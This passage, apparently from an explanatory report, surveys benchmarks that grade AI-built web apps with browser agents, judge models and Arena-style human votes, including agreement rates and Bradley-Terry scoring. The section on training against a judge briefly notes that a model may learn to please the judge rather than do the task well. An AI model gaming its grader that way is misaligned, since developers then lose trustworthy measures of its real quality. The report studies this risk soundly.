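A better test would give the same model the same tasks with and without a browser. A comparison in *Partial Routing* (2026), a paper on how a lead model can delegate parts of its work, comes a little closer. The lead model used a browser in 9 of 15 builds under one arrangement and 1 of 15 under another, and the scores were 87.9 and 88.1, respectively. This is weak evidence against a large effect of browser testing on scores, because it comes from a single run and the lead model's helpers may have done some testing themselves.

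Tran and colleagues used 20 of the apps to test whether vision helped the models. Without image input, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, but Claude Opus 4.6 in its thinking mode scored about the same. Even without images, all three beat the open-weight models.

They also tried low, medium and maximum reasoning effort on 20 apps. More effort clearly helped the GPT model and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. Tran and colleagues say this is because Claude's effort setting is only a guide, and the model adjusts its thinking to the difficulty of the task. Reporting the effort setting therefore matters more for some models' scores than for others.

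### How far to trust the agent's verdicts

All these results depend on a browser agent's judgement, so Tran and colleagues compared that judgement with people's. They used 18 apps that three models had built from six specifications, with 1,401 substeps in all. Two people from a group of three tested each app by hand, without knowing which model had built it. Four language models tested the same apps through Browser Use.

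| Tester | Share of substeps with the same verdict as a human tester |
|---|---|
| Another person | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the benchmark's evaluator) | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-5.2 agreed with people less than half the time, which is worse than chance, so its errors must have been systematic. Marking nearly every substep as failed would produce a figure like this, for example, but Tran and colleagues do not give the cause.

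The same GPT-5.2 came third at building apps, so evaluators cannot assume that a good builder will also be a good tester. They should check each testing model against people before using it. Price makes it tempting to skip this check. GPT-5.2 cost 9 cents per workflow, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.48, a rate at which testing one model's 50 apps would cost about $700.

Even at 86% agreement, the verdicts differ on about one substep in seven. If these disagreements fell at random, all ten verdicts in a workflow would match only 23% of the time. They probably cluster, since an agent that fails to log in will also fail the substeps that follow, so whole workflows should match much more often. But Tran and colleagues report agreement only for substeps, while the scores depend on whole workflows.

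Some of the disagreements are human mistakes. Krishnan found that the agent often looked for a function more persistently than people did, and passed substeps that a person had wrongly failed. Agents can also make mistakes. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as judges of search results, data and office files, lists four causes: the agent does not use a tool it needs, uses the wrong one, misreads the result, or reasons badly from correct evidence.

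Slack's *Agentic Testing* measured how often an agent fails when operating a real product, the workplace messaging service Slack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a set of browser tools from Playwright, never failed on a task of 15 to 20 steps, such as replying to a message, but failed in about 12% of runs on a search task of 25 to 30 steps. When it controlled the browser through the command line, it failed in about 12% of runs on the shorter task and 20% on the longer one. Many of those failures came from log-in and timing problems in the test set-up.

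Since Slack is a finished product, bugs in Slack probably didn't cause most of these failures. Long workflows may therefore lower a benchmark score even when the app works. They may also explain some of the drop in scores on complex apps in Vibe Code Bench, though its agent used different browser software.

For a ranking, it matters most that the agent judges all models by the same standard. The Claude evaluator did not rank a Claude model first, but the agreement figures cannot show whether it scores Claude's apps more leniently, because they combine apps by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

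The evaluator was also fairly consistent. When it tested the same 18 apps five times, the average scores had standard errors of 1 to 3 points. Most of the variation came from differences between builds, which accounted for 74% to 93% of the total variance when each of the three models built its six apps five times. One set of six apps by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 37.6% over the repeated tests, but its five sets of builds from the same specifications averaged 19.4%. Six apps are too few to rank models. This variation tends to average out over 50 apps, so gaps of 20 or 30 points in the March results are credible, but gaps of 4 or 5 points are open to doubt.

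### Other benchmarks that use browser agents

WebGen-Bench, an earlier benchmark, has 101 short requests for whole web projects and about 600 tests, which a browser agent carries out. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that these tests cover only 49% of the elements that the requests call for, so a model could leave out many of the remaining elements without lowering its score.

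Tsai and colleagues built WebUIProof, a benchmark of 219 tasks, of which 149 are general pages, such as dashboards and games, and 70 are interactive 3D simulations. The specifications run to several hundred words and name the required elements. To create the tests, an agent explored example pages, listed their elements and wrote tests for each, adding more wherever it had missed something. The roughly 3,000 tests cover 97% of the required elements. The software turns each result into static files that need no server, so WebUIProof is a purer test of front ends than Vibe Code Bench.

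A browser agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B rates each task as fully, partly or not completed, and partial completion earns half a mark. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025, scored 46.1% on general pages and 40.2% on 3D simulations.

The two scores are similar but have different causes. On general pages, 30.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts did not build. All of its 3D simulations built, but about half of the results failed the tests entirely. Build failures also affected the ranking on general pages. Llama 4 Maverick came sixth overall because 46.6% of its attempts did not build, but the pages that did build earned about 76% of the possible marks, compared with 66% for Claude Sonnet 4. (The tasks on which Llama's code built may have been the easier ones.)

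Tsai and colleagues compared the agent's ratings with people's on 100 general pages from each of three models. The ratings matched 82% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, such as "partly" and "fully". Raising the agent's limit from 5 to 15 actions increased agreement from 80.0% to 86.7%.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the open-weight model of the same name, introduces an internal test suite called CC-Bench-V2. For the front-end tasks, an agent judge checks the finished projects. The report gives separate rates for projects that build successfully, individual requirements met, and whole tasks completed. The last two rates can differ widely, as similar rates did in the tests by Qiao and colleagues.

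*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) comes from Replit, which runs an app-building service, and Georgian, an investor in Replit. Its tasks are based on 15 apps that Replit's users had requested. The requirements are in plain language and, unlike the prompt of Vibe Code Bench, do not require any particular technology. Models have to build apps from scratch and add features to existing ones.

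The evaluator writes a short piece of browser code, looks at the result and decides what to write next. According to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), this lets it test files, offline use and apps with several user groups, which would be hard by clicking alone.

Zhong and colleagues report that this evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. That is higher than both the 86% for Vibe Code Bench and the agreement between people on that benchmark. A better evaluator may partly explain the difference, but ViBench's steps may also leave less room for interpretation, and the human experts may have worked differently. Finding out which evaluator is more accurate would require testing both on the same apps.

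The benchmarks also differ in how they turn single checks into a score. For the bill-splitting app with its ten workflows, the choice of rule decides almost everything:

| Scoring rule | Benchmark with this kind of rule | Score of the same app |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single checks passed | GLM-5 report, for requirements | 95% |
| Share of workflows with at least 90% of substeps passed | Vibe Code Bench, original rule | 90% |
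| Full marks for complete workflows, half marks for partial ones | WebUIProof | 85% |
| Share of workflows with every substep passed | Vibe Code Bench since November 2026 | 70% |
| Whole app correct or not | ViBench; GLM-5 report, for tasks | 0% |

ViBench's main measure is the strictest because it counts only results that are fully correct on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 46% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 42%, while no open-weight model exceeded 12%. On Vibe Code Bench, only 6 of GPT-5.2's 50 apps (12%) passed all their workflows, even with the 90% threshold, so ViBench's tasks were probably easier or its tests less extensive. Newer models soon did much better on ViBench. In May 2026, Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* gave two of them scores above 86% on 24 apps built from scratch.

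The models did better at adding features to a sound reference app than at building an app from scratch, although Vaezipoor considers adding features harder because the model first has to understand the existing code. When the models had to extend apps they had built themselves, seven of the nine did worse than on the reference app, and complete failures became much more common, as faults in the first version carried over into the second.

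## Grading appearance and interaction with judge models

Workflow tests such as those in Vibe Code Bench do not grade design, so evaluators usually use a judge model to grade appearance and ease of use. A judge model needs no reference design and can accept layouts the evaluators did not anticipate, but its score depends on what evidence it receives and how well it interprets it.

### From evidence to a score

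Software first collects evidence, which can be the code, screenshots from several moments, a video that also captures animations, or a log of what an agent clicked and which errors appeared. The judge then marks the page against a rubric (a list of criteria), and a formula combines the marks.

Here is a short invented rubric for the bill-splitting app, with ten marks per criterion and the marks that one app might get:

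| Criterion | Evidence | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| The debts stand out from the rest of the page | Screenshot | 9 |
| All text is easy to read against its background | Screenshot | 10 |
| A saved expense appears in the list | Screenshots before and after the click | 10 |
| After the dinner and the taxi, Chloe's debts add up to 40 euros | Screenshot after both entries | 10 |
| A negative amount brings up an error message | Video or log | 0 |
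| The rule for splitting a bill is in one place | Code | 8 |

The ordinary average is 47 out of 60, or 78%. In WebCompass, Lei and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead, which divides the number of criteria by the sum of 1/r, where r is the share of marks that each criterion earned. They count a zero as one mark to avoid dividing by zero. The app then gets 6 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.8), or 39%, so one missing error message halves its score. The purpose is to stop good looks from making up for a broken function. (WebCompass applies the formula separately to each of three dimensions, which limits the damage to one of them.)

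The wording of the criteria also matters. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rebuild 175 web pages from screen recordings, and the judge answers between 32 and 248 yes-or-no questions about each page. Every question must concern something visible and check exactly one property. "A green 'Add expense' button sits below the form" therefore becomes three questions, about whether the button exists, whether it is below the form and whether it is green.

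Checklist questions leave little room for interpretation, but they give a button's colour as much weight as whether the button exists. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids checklists for this reason. Its judge considers all the faults together and gives one mark for functionality and one for aesthetics.

### Four benchmarks and what models find hardest

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest procedure of the four. Its tasks include web apps, games, simulations and drawings, and the tested model answers each in a single reply. A script interacts with the result and takes one screenshot before, one during and one after the interaction. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the screenshots, the code and a ten-item checklist for that task, split evenly between what the user sees and the code.

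Three screenshots cannot show much of a long interaction, so WebCompass (Lei et al.) uses an agent to judge its 326 tasks that involve building a new website. The agent writes a checklist, which it may not change later, then uses the site in a browser and writes small test programs. If a test cannot find the "Add expense" button, for example, the agent may change how the test looks for the button but not what the button has to do. The evaluation discards any mark that is not supported by a screenshot, test result or log entry. The other 1,200 tasks are edits and repairs, for which a judge compares screenshots from before and after the change and reads the code.

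Cookie-Bench separates evidence collection from final grading. A model first looks at the opened page and gives provisional marks. An agent then explores the page freely while software records video and sound, and the judge sets the final marks afterwards. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had written a Super Mario game whose code looked complete, and the provisional mark for functionality was 8 out of 10. The agent then found that Mario could not jump far enough to clear the first gap. The mark fell only to 7, a mild penalty for a fault that may stop the player near the start.

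*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides grading among three agents. A "Build Engineer" starts the project and awards up to 15 points for how smoothly it starts. A "Code Engineer" awards up to 30 for the code and for following instructions, and a "UI Tester", which sees only the running page, awards up to 45 for appearance and interaction. The agents apply the same criteria to every model's response to a given request, but they adapt the specific checks to each project. For example, an app with one long page would be tested with different clicks from an app with three steps.

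The tester writes checks for the elements it finds, and a criterion gets no points if any of its checks fails. An ambitious app with many controls may therefore have more chances to lose points than a plain one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Hardest for the models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArtifactsBench* (July 2025) | 1,825 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview), 57.0 of 100 | Intensive interaction; management systems | Same order for up to 91.0% of pairs |
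| WebCompass (April 2026) | 1,526 | Claude Opus 4.5, 67.4 of 100 | Visual quality, according to its designers | Correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 |
| *Cookie-Bench* (May 2026) | 1,000 | Claude Opus 4.7, 83.3 of 100 as an agent in React and 84.2 for a single HTML file | Graphics and animation | Same order for 61.6% of pairs |
| *LiveEvalBench* (August 2026) | 100 | Claude Opus 4.7, 70.7 of 90 | Behaviour of the running page | Same verdict on 85.7% of criteria |

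The four benchmarks tested more than 30, 10, 13 and 11 models, respectively. None tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the best scores in the table do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Lei and colleagues call visual quality the most persistent weakness. Their figures support this for edits, where all ten models scored lowest on appearance. But for new websites, eight of the ten scored lower on implementing the specified functions than on design, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did worse on design. In repairs, the hardest part was finding the cause of the fault, for which the best score was 54.2.

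Most of the other results also suggest that behaviour is harder to get right than appearance. In LiveEvalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 73% of the points for the running page but 84% of those for build and code. In WebVR, the best score for overall style was 89.8%, while the best for interaction and motion was 60.1%. On Cookie-Bench's interactive pages in React, ten of the 13 models got higher marks for aesthetics than for functionality. But marks for different qualities may not be on the same scale, and a judge that overlooks ugly spacing will also make design seem easy. WebVR's yes-or-no questions are less open to this problem than Cookie-Bench's overall marks.

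### How often judges agree with people

The agreement figures in the table measure different things. A correlation of 0.93 means the judge's marks rise and fall with people's marks, but the judge could still put two good pages in the wrong order. The figures for pairs measure how often the judge and people agree on the order of two pages, but they depend on how different the pages are. Cookie-Bench's figure comes from four models whose React scores were all between 75 and 80, so many of the pairs were close. Its judge also had to predict ties.

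A ranking of models can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. The ArtifactsBench ranking was 94.4% consistent with that of WebDev Arena, which is based on human votes. A score of 100% would mean that both put the models in the same order.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judge models agree with human experts. The experts used a detailed rubric to relabel 654 pairs of pages that WebDev Arena's users had already voted on. The best judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of pairs, while human judges agreed on 84.6%. Agreement was over 8 points higher on average when judges compared the two pages directly than when they marked each page alone. This is a drawback for most benchmarks, which mark pages alone so that they can add a new model without comparing it with every old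 one.

Li and colleagues relabelled the pairs because the voters' choices were unreliable. In a sample of 100 pairs, experts working without a rubric matched the original votes only 53% of the time, or 77.4% excluding ties.

*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (April 2026) compared two ways of scoring pages on 200 WebDev Arena pairs without ties. In the first, the judge gave each page a single score from 1 to 10. In the second, it gave each page four scores on the same scale, two based only on the visible page and two based only on the code, and software averaged them.

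| The judge's marks | One overall mark | Average of four marks |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the voter's choice | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| Are equal | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Favour the other page | 23.0% | 22.0% |

Agreement rose by 21 points, but disagreement fell by only one. Using four marks mostly reduced the number of draws, as one would expect from a finer scale. It also resolved them better than coin tosses, which would have gone against the voters about half the time. When the judge had a preference, it agreed with the voters 68% of the time with one mark and 76% with four. The second figure is close to the experts' 77.4%, so a better judge might not match these votes much more often. The test doesn't show whether the gain came from having more marks or from looking at the page and the code separately.

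Dai and colleagues compared both rubrics and kinds of evidence. Five design experts chose the better of two pages in 50 cases, and three judge models did the same with and without the rubric. The table gives the average agreement of the three judges with the experts:

| Evidence | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video only | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

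The rubric always helped. Adding the code to the video helped only when there was a rubric, perhaps because a judge without clear questions cannot pick out the relevant parts of several hundred lines of code. The best judge, Kimi K2.5, reached 96% (48 of 50 cases) when given the video, the code and the rubric. With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be below 90%.

Li and colleagues found that rubrics mattered less. Judges that compared two pages did about as well without criteria as with them, while judges that marked one page at a time did much better with yes-or-no questions than with five-point scales. A rubric seems to matter most when the judge has no second page to compare with. In WebVR, the rubric also gives the judge details of the recording that the models had to copy.

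How much screenshots help a judge model depends on what they show and which model is judging. In WebDevJudge, adding a screenshot of the opening page raised GPT-4.1's agreement only from 69.6% to 70.3%, since it doesn't show what happens after a click. In ArtifactsBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with front-end engineers on 79.1% of pairs with the code alone, 74.9% with the screenshots alone and 91.0% with the code and all three screenshots. The screenshots did not improve the agreement of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a weaker judge.

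The timing of the verdict can matter more than any of this. When Yang and colleagues let the judge give marks after every step of the exploration, its agreement with people fell from 61.6% to 40.6%. A judge that only read the code did better, at 53.8%. They attribute the drop to an early verdict, which biases how the judge interprets everything that follows.

### Where judges go wrong

Judge models often read criteria too literally. In one WebDevJudge case, the request called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labeled "Presentation". The instructions were to accept equivalent features, and people accepted it, but a language model and a browser agent both rejected it. For the bill-splitting app, such a judge might look for "Who owes whom" and fail a page that lists the same debts under "Settle up".

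A judge that reads only code has the opposite weakness and accepts features that do not work. Li and colleagues built 502 test cases, each asking whether a page could perform a certain task:

| Judge | Share of its passes that were correct | Share of working features that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 69.6% | 93.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% |

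More than a quarter of the features that GPT-4.1 passed did not work. The agent made fewer errors of this kind but failed about 30% of the working features, often because it could not navigate the page. Overall, GPT-4.1 and the agent were each right in 75.1% of cases. Li and colleagues then accepted an interactive feature if either kind of judge passed it, which raised agreement with the experts by only about one point.

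Dai and colleagues report that a judge with only the code can give high marks to a page that an error has left blank. They do not say how often this happens. The fault is obvious when the judge also gets a video. Lei and colleagues instead use a fixed rule that gives a new website zero for both function and design if it does not start, regardless of its code.

Visual defects are harder to guard against, because the judge may see the page and still miss the fault. In Cookie-Bench, even the full procedure agreed with people about which of two pages looked better in only 54.6% of pairs. A judge given only the code agreed in 52.0% of pairs, and adding one screenshot lowered that to 36.5%. Some defects don't appear in the screenshots at all. ArtifactsBench takes its screenshots in a window of 1,024 by 768 pixels, which cannot show that a table runs off the edge of a phone screen. Wang and colleagues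 designed their system so that evaluators can add testers for such cases, for example one that can only use touch or one that sees the page as a colour-blind person would.

A judge's preference can also depend on the order in which it sees two pages. When Li and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4.1 kept its preference in only 83% of pairs, and when its preference changed, it nearly always favoured whichever page came second. Telling the judge to ignore the order did not fix this. The effect on overall agreement with the experts was small, at most 1.5 points for the three judges tested, but it could matter in a comparison that always shows one model's page second. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders.

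In LiveEvalBench, repeated evaluations of the same project produced scores with an average standard deviation of 23.8 points out of 90. Taking the majority verdict of three evaluations reduced this to 17.6. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 requests reduces the uncertainty in a model's total to about 1.8 points, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. Dividing the work among three agents also made the scores more informative. A single agent gave each of 70 projects either 0 or the full 90 points, while three agents sharing the work gave 49 of them intermediate scores.

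Some failures come from the test software. Yang and colleagues found that all 856 installation failures among the HTML pages were timeouts in their own test setup, and that errors in the models' code caused only 21% of the failures in React.

### Judges that grade their own family

A judge might prefer pages by its own model family, because they reflect the same habits and taste. In three of the benchmarks, the family that supplied the judge also came first:

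| Benchmark | Judge | Leader | Lead over the best model from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ArtifactsBench* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 1.3 points |
| WebCompass | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7 points |
| *WebVR* | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.7 points |

This pattern is suspicious but does not prove bias. Evaluators choose judges that agree well with people, and a model that judges web pages well may also build them well. But the leads are so small that even a slight preference could account for them. In WebVR, Kimi K2.5 also wrote the descriptions used to make the benchmark's pages.

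Comparing a judge with people or a second judge can reveal a preference for its own model family only if the comparison is precise enough. Lei and colleagues found that most models' positions differed by at most one place between their ranking and the human one, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are only one place apart. They also chose their judge from three Claude models, without considering one from another family. Zhang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and got largely the same ranking, but most of the differences were among the top models, where a small bias would matter. Wang and colleagues compared two judges from different companies, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus, on 20 requests. The judges agreed on 90.1% of verdicts, compared with about 72% expected by chance. None of these comparisons measures the size of a family preference. That would take judges from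 several families and human verdicts on the same pages, with enough pages from each judge's own family.

### Training against a judge

Judge models are inexpensive enough to use during training, and Yang and colleagues built theirs partly to give developers quick feedback. But a model trained this way may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong.

*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement* shows how such training can work. A model with 14 billion parameters writes a page, a second model criticises the visible result, and the first model revises its code, up to three times. By the third revision, the judge's average mark had risen by 8.7%. When the researchers kept the version of each page that the judge had marked highest, the gain was 17.8%. Part of the extra gain is real, because keeping an earlier version helps when a revision makes the page worse. But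 the same judge chose the version and supplied the score, so some of the chosen pages probably got high marks by chance.

The researchers then trained the model on the chosen pages, which raised its marks for a single reply by 4.4%, again as scored by the same judge. The judge had agreed reasonably well with voters on ordinary pages, but it may agree less well on pages from a model trained on its choices. A safer test would use human votes and a judge from another model family. Yang and colleagues warn that automatic judges may reward polish over accessibility and robustness, and they recommend using theirs alongside human oversight.

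Alibaba Cloud describes QwenWebBench, which it uses for its Qwen models, as an internal benchmark in English and Chinese with seven categories: web design, web apps, games, SVG graphics, data visualisation, animation and 3D. Software renders each page, a judge model assesses the code and the visible result, and a formula turns the results into a rating like those used in chess. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for other companies' models to learn them in advance, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test with a different judge or checking whether the company tuned its models to the judge it uses.

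## Ranking models by human votes

Evaluators check judge models against human preferences, but they can also rank models by those preferences directly. Arena has done this for web pages since December 2024, first with WebDev Arena and since November 2025 with its successor, Code Arena. (Arena began as a project of the research group LMSYS, and as a company it first used the name LMArena.)

### From a request to a vote

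A contest in WebDev Arena went as follows:

1. A user typed a request, such as "Build an app to split bills with friends", or clicked one of the sample requests on the opening page.
2. The site sent the request to two models, along with the same standing instructions.
3. Each model wrote a React component in a single file. The site ran each app in its own virtual machine and showed the two side by side, without the models' names.
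4. The user tried both apps and voted for one of them, or voted for a tie or "both bad".
5. The site revealed the names.

Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes on anonymous models count, so that models don't win votes for having a famous name. Users can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes do not affect the ranking. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the site showed voters even the apps that had errors, so a model could lose a vote because its code did not run.

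The standing instructions limited what the votes could measure. When the programmer Simon Willison started a request by telling the models not to use React, both built React apps anyway. He concluded that the site was really a test of React, TypeScript (a stricter variant of JavaScript) and the styling library Tailwind.

In Code Arena, users still submit a request, compare two anonymous apps and vote, but the models now build the apps agentically instead of in one shot. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes how a model creates and edits a project's files and runs commands, while the user can watch the app take shape and read its code. The system logs every action and stores the model version and response time with each vote. Since February 2026, Arena has also ranked plain HTML pages and multi-file React applications separately.

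LMArena did not carry over votes from WebDev Arena to the new leaderboard, because they came from a different environment with different rules. By 19 June 2026, Arena had 391,241 votes on 90 models.

### How votes become scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of votes won, but that would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the opponents into account. It gives every model a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

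P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A model with strength 3 would thus beat a model with strength 2 in 60% of votes. To get more convenient numbers, Arena converts each strength into a score, R = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(s). Solving for s, putting the result into the first formula and dividing top and bottom by s_A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The 1000 cancels out, so only the difference between two scores matters. If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning, or a chance of about 91%.

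Software estimates the models' strengths by finding the set of scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable. If there were only two models and one had won 60 of 100 votes, the best fit would be a gap of 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With 90 models, no set of scores matches every pair's results exactly, so the software finds the set that best fits all the votes together.

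Arena's first chatbot ranking used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who can improve with practice, but a released model normally stays the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives this as a reason for switching to Bradley-Terry, which also produced steadier ratings. WebDev Arena used Bradley-Terry from the start.

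Arena appears to use base 10 for its ratings, which affects the chance of winning that a gap implies. A lead of 58 points means a 58% chance in base 10, but 54% with natural logarithms. In an explanation of an extended version of its method, Arena writes that it multiplies the statistical model's coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, but it doesn't name the base. Its earlier rating code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, sets the scale to 400, the base to 10 and the starting rating to 1000. The published margins of error also fit base 10. For a model with 2,159 votes against evenly matched opponents, the expected margin is about ±15 points in base 10 and ±34 with natural logarithms, and Arena's front-end board shows ±15 for such a model.

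That model is Claude Fable 5.2, which led the board of 29 November 2026. These are three of the scores that ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported from it:

| Model and effort setting | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1822 ±15 | 2,159 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1764 ±8 | 9,541 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1658 ±6 | 23,561 |

Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, is 58 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Its chance of winning a vote between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−58/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.716), or about 58%. It is 164 points ahead of Kimi K3, which was in 23rd place, so its chance against that model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−164/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.389), or about 72%. Kimi K3 should therefore win about 28% of votes between the two.

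The method can make this second forecast even if voters have never compared the two models directly. The scores give Claude Fable 5.2 odds of 1.40 to 1 against GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra odds of 1.84 to 1 against Kimi K3. Multiplying them gives Claude Fable 5.2 odds of 2.57 to 1 against Kimi K3, which is again 72%. This works only if quality can be measured on a single scale. It would fail if, for example, voters preferred A's pages to B's for their looks and B's to C's for their functions, but C's to A's for their looks.

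### Ties and margins of error

LMSYS extended the method to ties by counting each one as half a win and half a loss, so the 58% is an expected share of points rather than of outright wins. Arena found that 26% of WebDev Arena votes were ties of some kind. At that rate, a 58% share could mean 45 wins, 26 ties and 29 losses in 100 votes.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises rating systems that don't model ties, since ties make up a large share of the votes. One alternative predicts a tie whenever two models' strengths differ by less than some threshold. This would show how often two models are too close for voters to pick a winner, which is hidden when a tie counts as half a win for each model.

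Each model also gets half a point for a tie whatever the reason for it. Two bill-splitting apps that both crash are scored the same as two excellent ones. Voters judged both apps bad in 18% of WebDev Arena votes, and these made up more than two thirds of the ties. An Arena score therefore measures how a model compares with the others on the board, but not whether its apps work.

The margins on the board are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in the votes. They shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes. If the errors of two scores are independent, the margin of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, that is √(15² + 8²) = 17 points, which puts the lead between 41 and 75 points and the chance of winning between 56% and 61%. Against Kimi K3, the chance of winning is between 70% and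 74%.

Arena also converts the intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above this model's lower end. GPT-6 Astra was sixth on 29 November, with an interval from 1756 to 1772. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had intervals entirely above that, so its best place was third. Among the top ten, eight other models had intervals reaching above 1756, so it could also have been ninth, and a move from sixth place to fourth would have been noise.

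New models have far fewer votes than old ones, as the table shows. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a study that fitted several rating systems to part of two sets of votes and tested them on the rest. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, while Glicko, a system used in e-sports, handled uneven numbers better. To correct for the imbalance, Arena began in July 2025 to give less weight to votes on pairs of models that are compared often. This widened the intervals and produced more ties in the ranking. The study tested the version of Bradley-Terry that Arena adopted in December 2023, so the criticism may apply less to the current scores.

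### What Arena found in its own votes

Many WebDev Arena users clicked the sample requests on the opening page instead of writing their own, so a model could have gained a lot by doing well on a few popular tasks. To test for this, Arena removed repeated requests, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, and recalculated the scores. Only a few models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, swapped places, so the ranking did not depend much on the sample requests.

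The form in which a model had to deliver its code mattered more. WebDev Arena asked models to fill in a template with separate fields for a commentary, the required libraries, the command for installing them, and the code. (For models that could not do this, a second, smaller model sorted the reply into the fields.) Arena then let versions of o1, o3-mini and Gemini compete both with and without the template. All did better without it, by 13 to 89 points, with the largest gain for a Gemini model. (Arena's text also gives 16 points as the smallest gain.)

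A model that gained 89 points would beat its own restricted version in about five votes for every three it lost. That gain is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on the 29 November 2026 leaderboard. The template hurt some models more than others, so it could change their ranking, and a low score might have reflected trouble with the template rather than poor web design.

Rankings also vary with the kind of page. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates the seven categories for front-end requests to 8 May 2026. Arena derived them from five months of requests by grouping similar ones and refining the groups:

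- Reference-based design, at about 29% of requests the most common category, asks for something modelled on a known product. One user wanted a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows.
- Brand, marketing and informational websites include company pages, portfolios and blogs.
- Data and analytics applications include dashboards and trackers, for example for the value of someone's cryptocurrency.
- Consumer products and platforms include shops, chat apps and booking sites.
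- Games have rules, goals and scores.
- Simulations, at about 15%, let users change an input and watch the effect, as in an app that plots a function together with its derivatives.
- Content creation and editing tools produce something else, such as a logo or a diagram.

The bill-splitting app would probably count as a consumer product, and perhaps also as a data application.

When Arena introduced the categories, it found that some models ranked higher in some categories than in others. GPT-5.5 at high effort was particularly strong in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out in marketing sites, reference-based design and consumer products. Claude Opus 4.7 in its thinking mode ranked high in every category. Older votes from WebDev Arena showed similar differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash was near the bottom for games but did much better on other tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 was better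 at job boards than at portfolio sites.

The ranking for dashboards is therefore a better guide for someone who wants a dashboard, but it is based on fewer votes. If 15% of Claude Fable 5.2's votes in November 2026 were about simulations, that would be around 330 votes, with a margin of error of at least ±37 points. The overall ranking depends on the mix of pages people request, which is changing. The share of requests for marketing sites, data applications and consumer products is growing, while the share for games and simulations is shrinking.

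### Design Arena and UI-Bench

Design Arena, another public voting site, collects more votes from each request. According to its *Methodology*, four models answer the request, and the user first chooses between A and B and then between C and D. The user next chooses between the two winners and between the two losers, which settles first and last place. A fifth vote between the remaining two models settles second. The site then calculates strengths with the Bradley-Terry model and converts them to scores with the formula 400 × log₁₀(strength). A gap of 58 points therefore means the same as on Arena's board, but the scores themselves can't be compared directly between the two sites, because the sites have different models and different starting points.

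Five votes from one user on one request contain less information than five votes from different people, because a user who loves dark backgrounds, for example, may favour the same page every time it appears. Unless the site accounts for this, its scores will look more certain than they are. Design Arena also counts every vote equally and filters none out, whereas Arena removes some.

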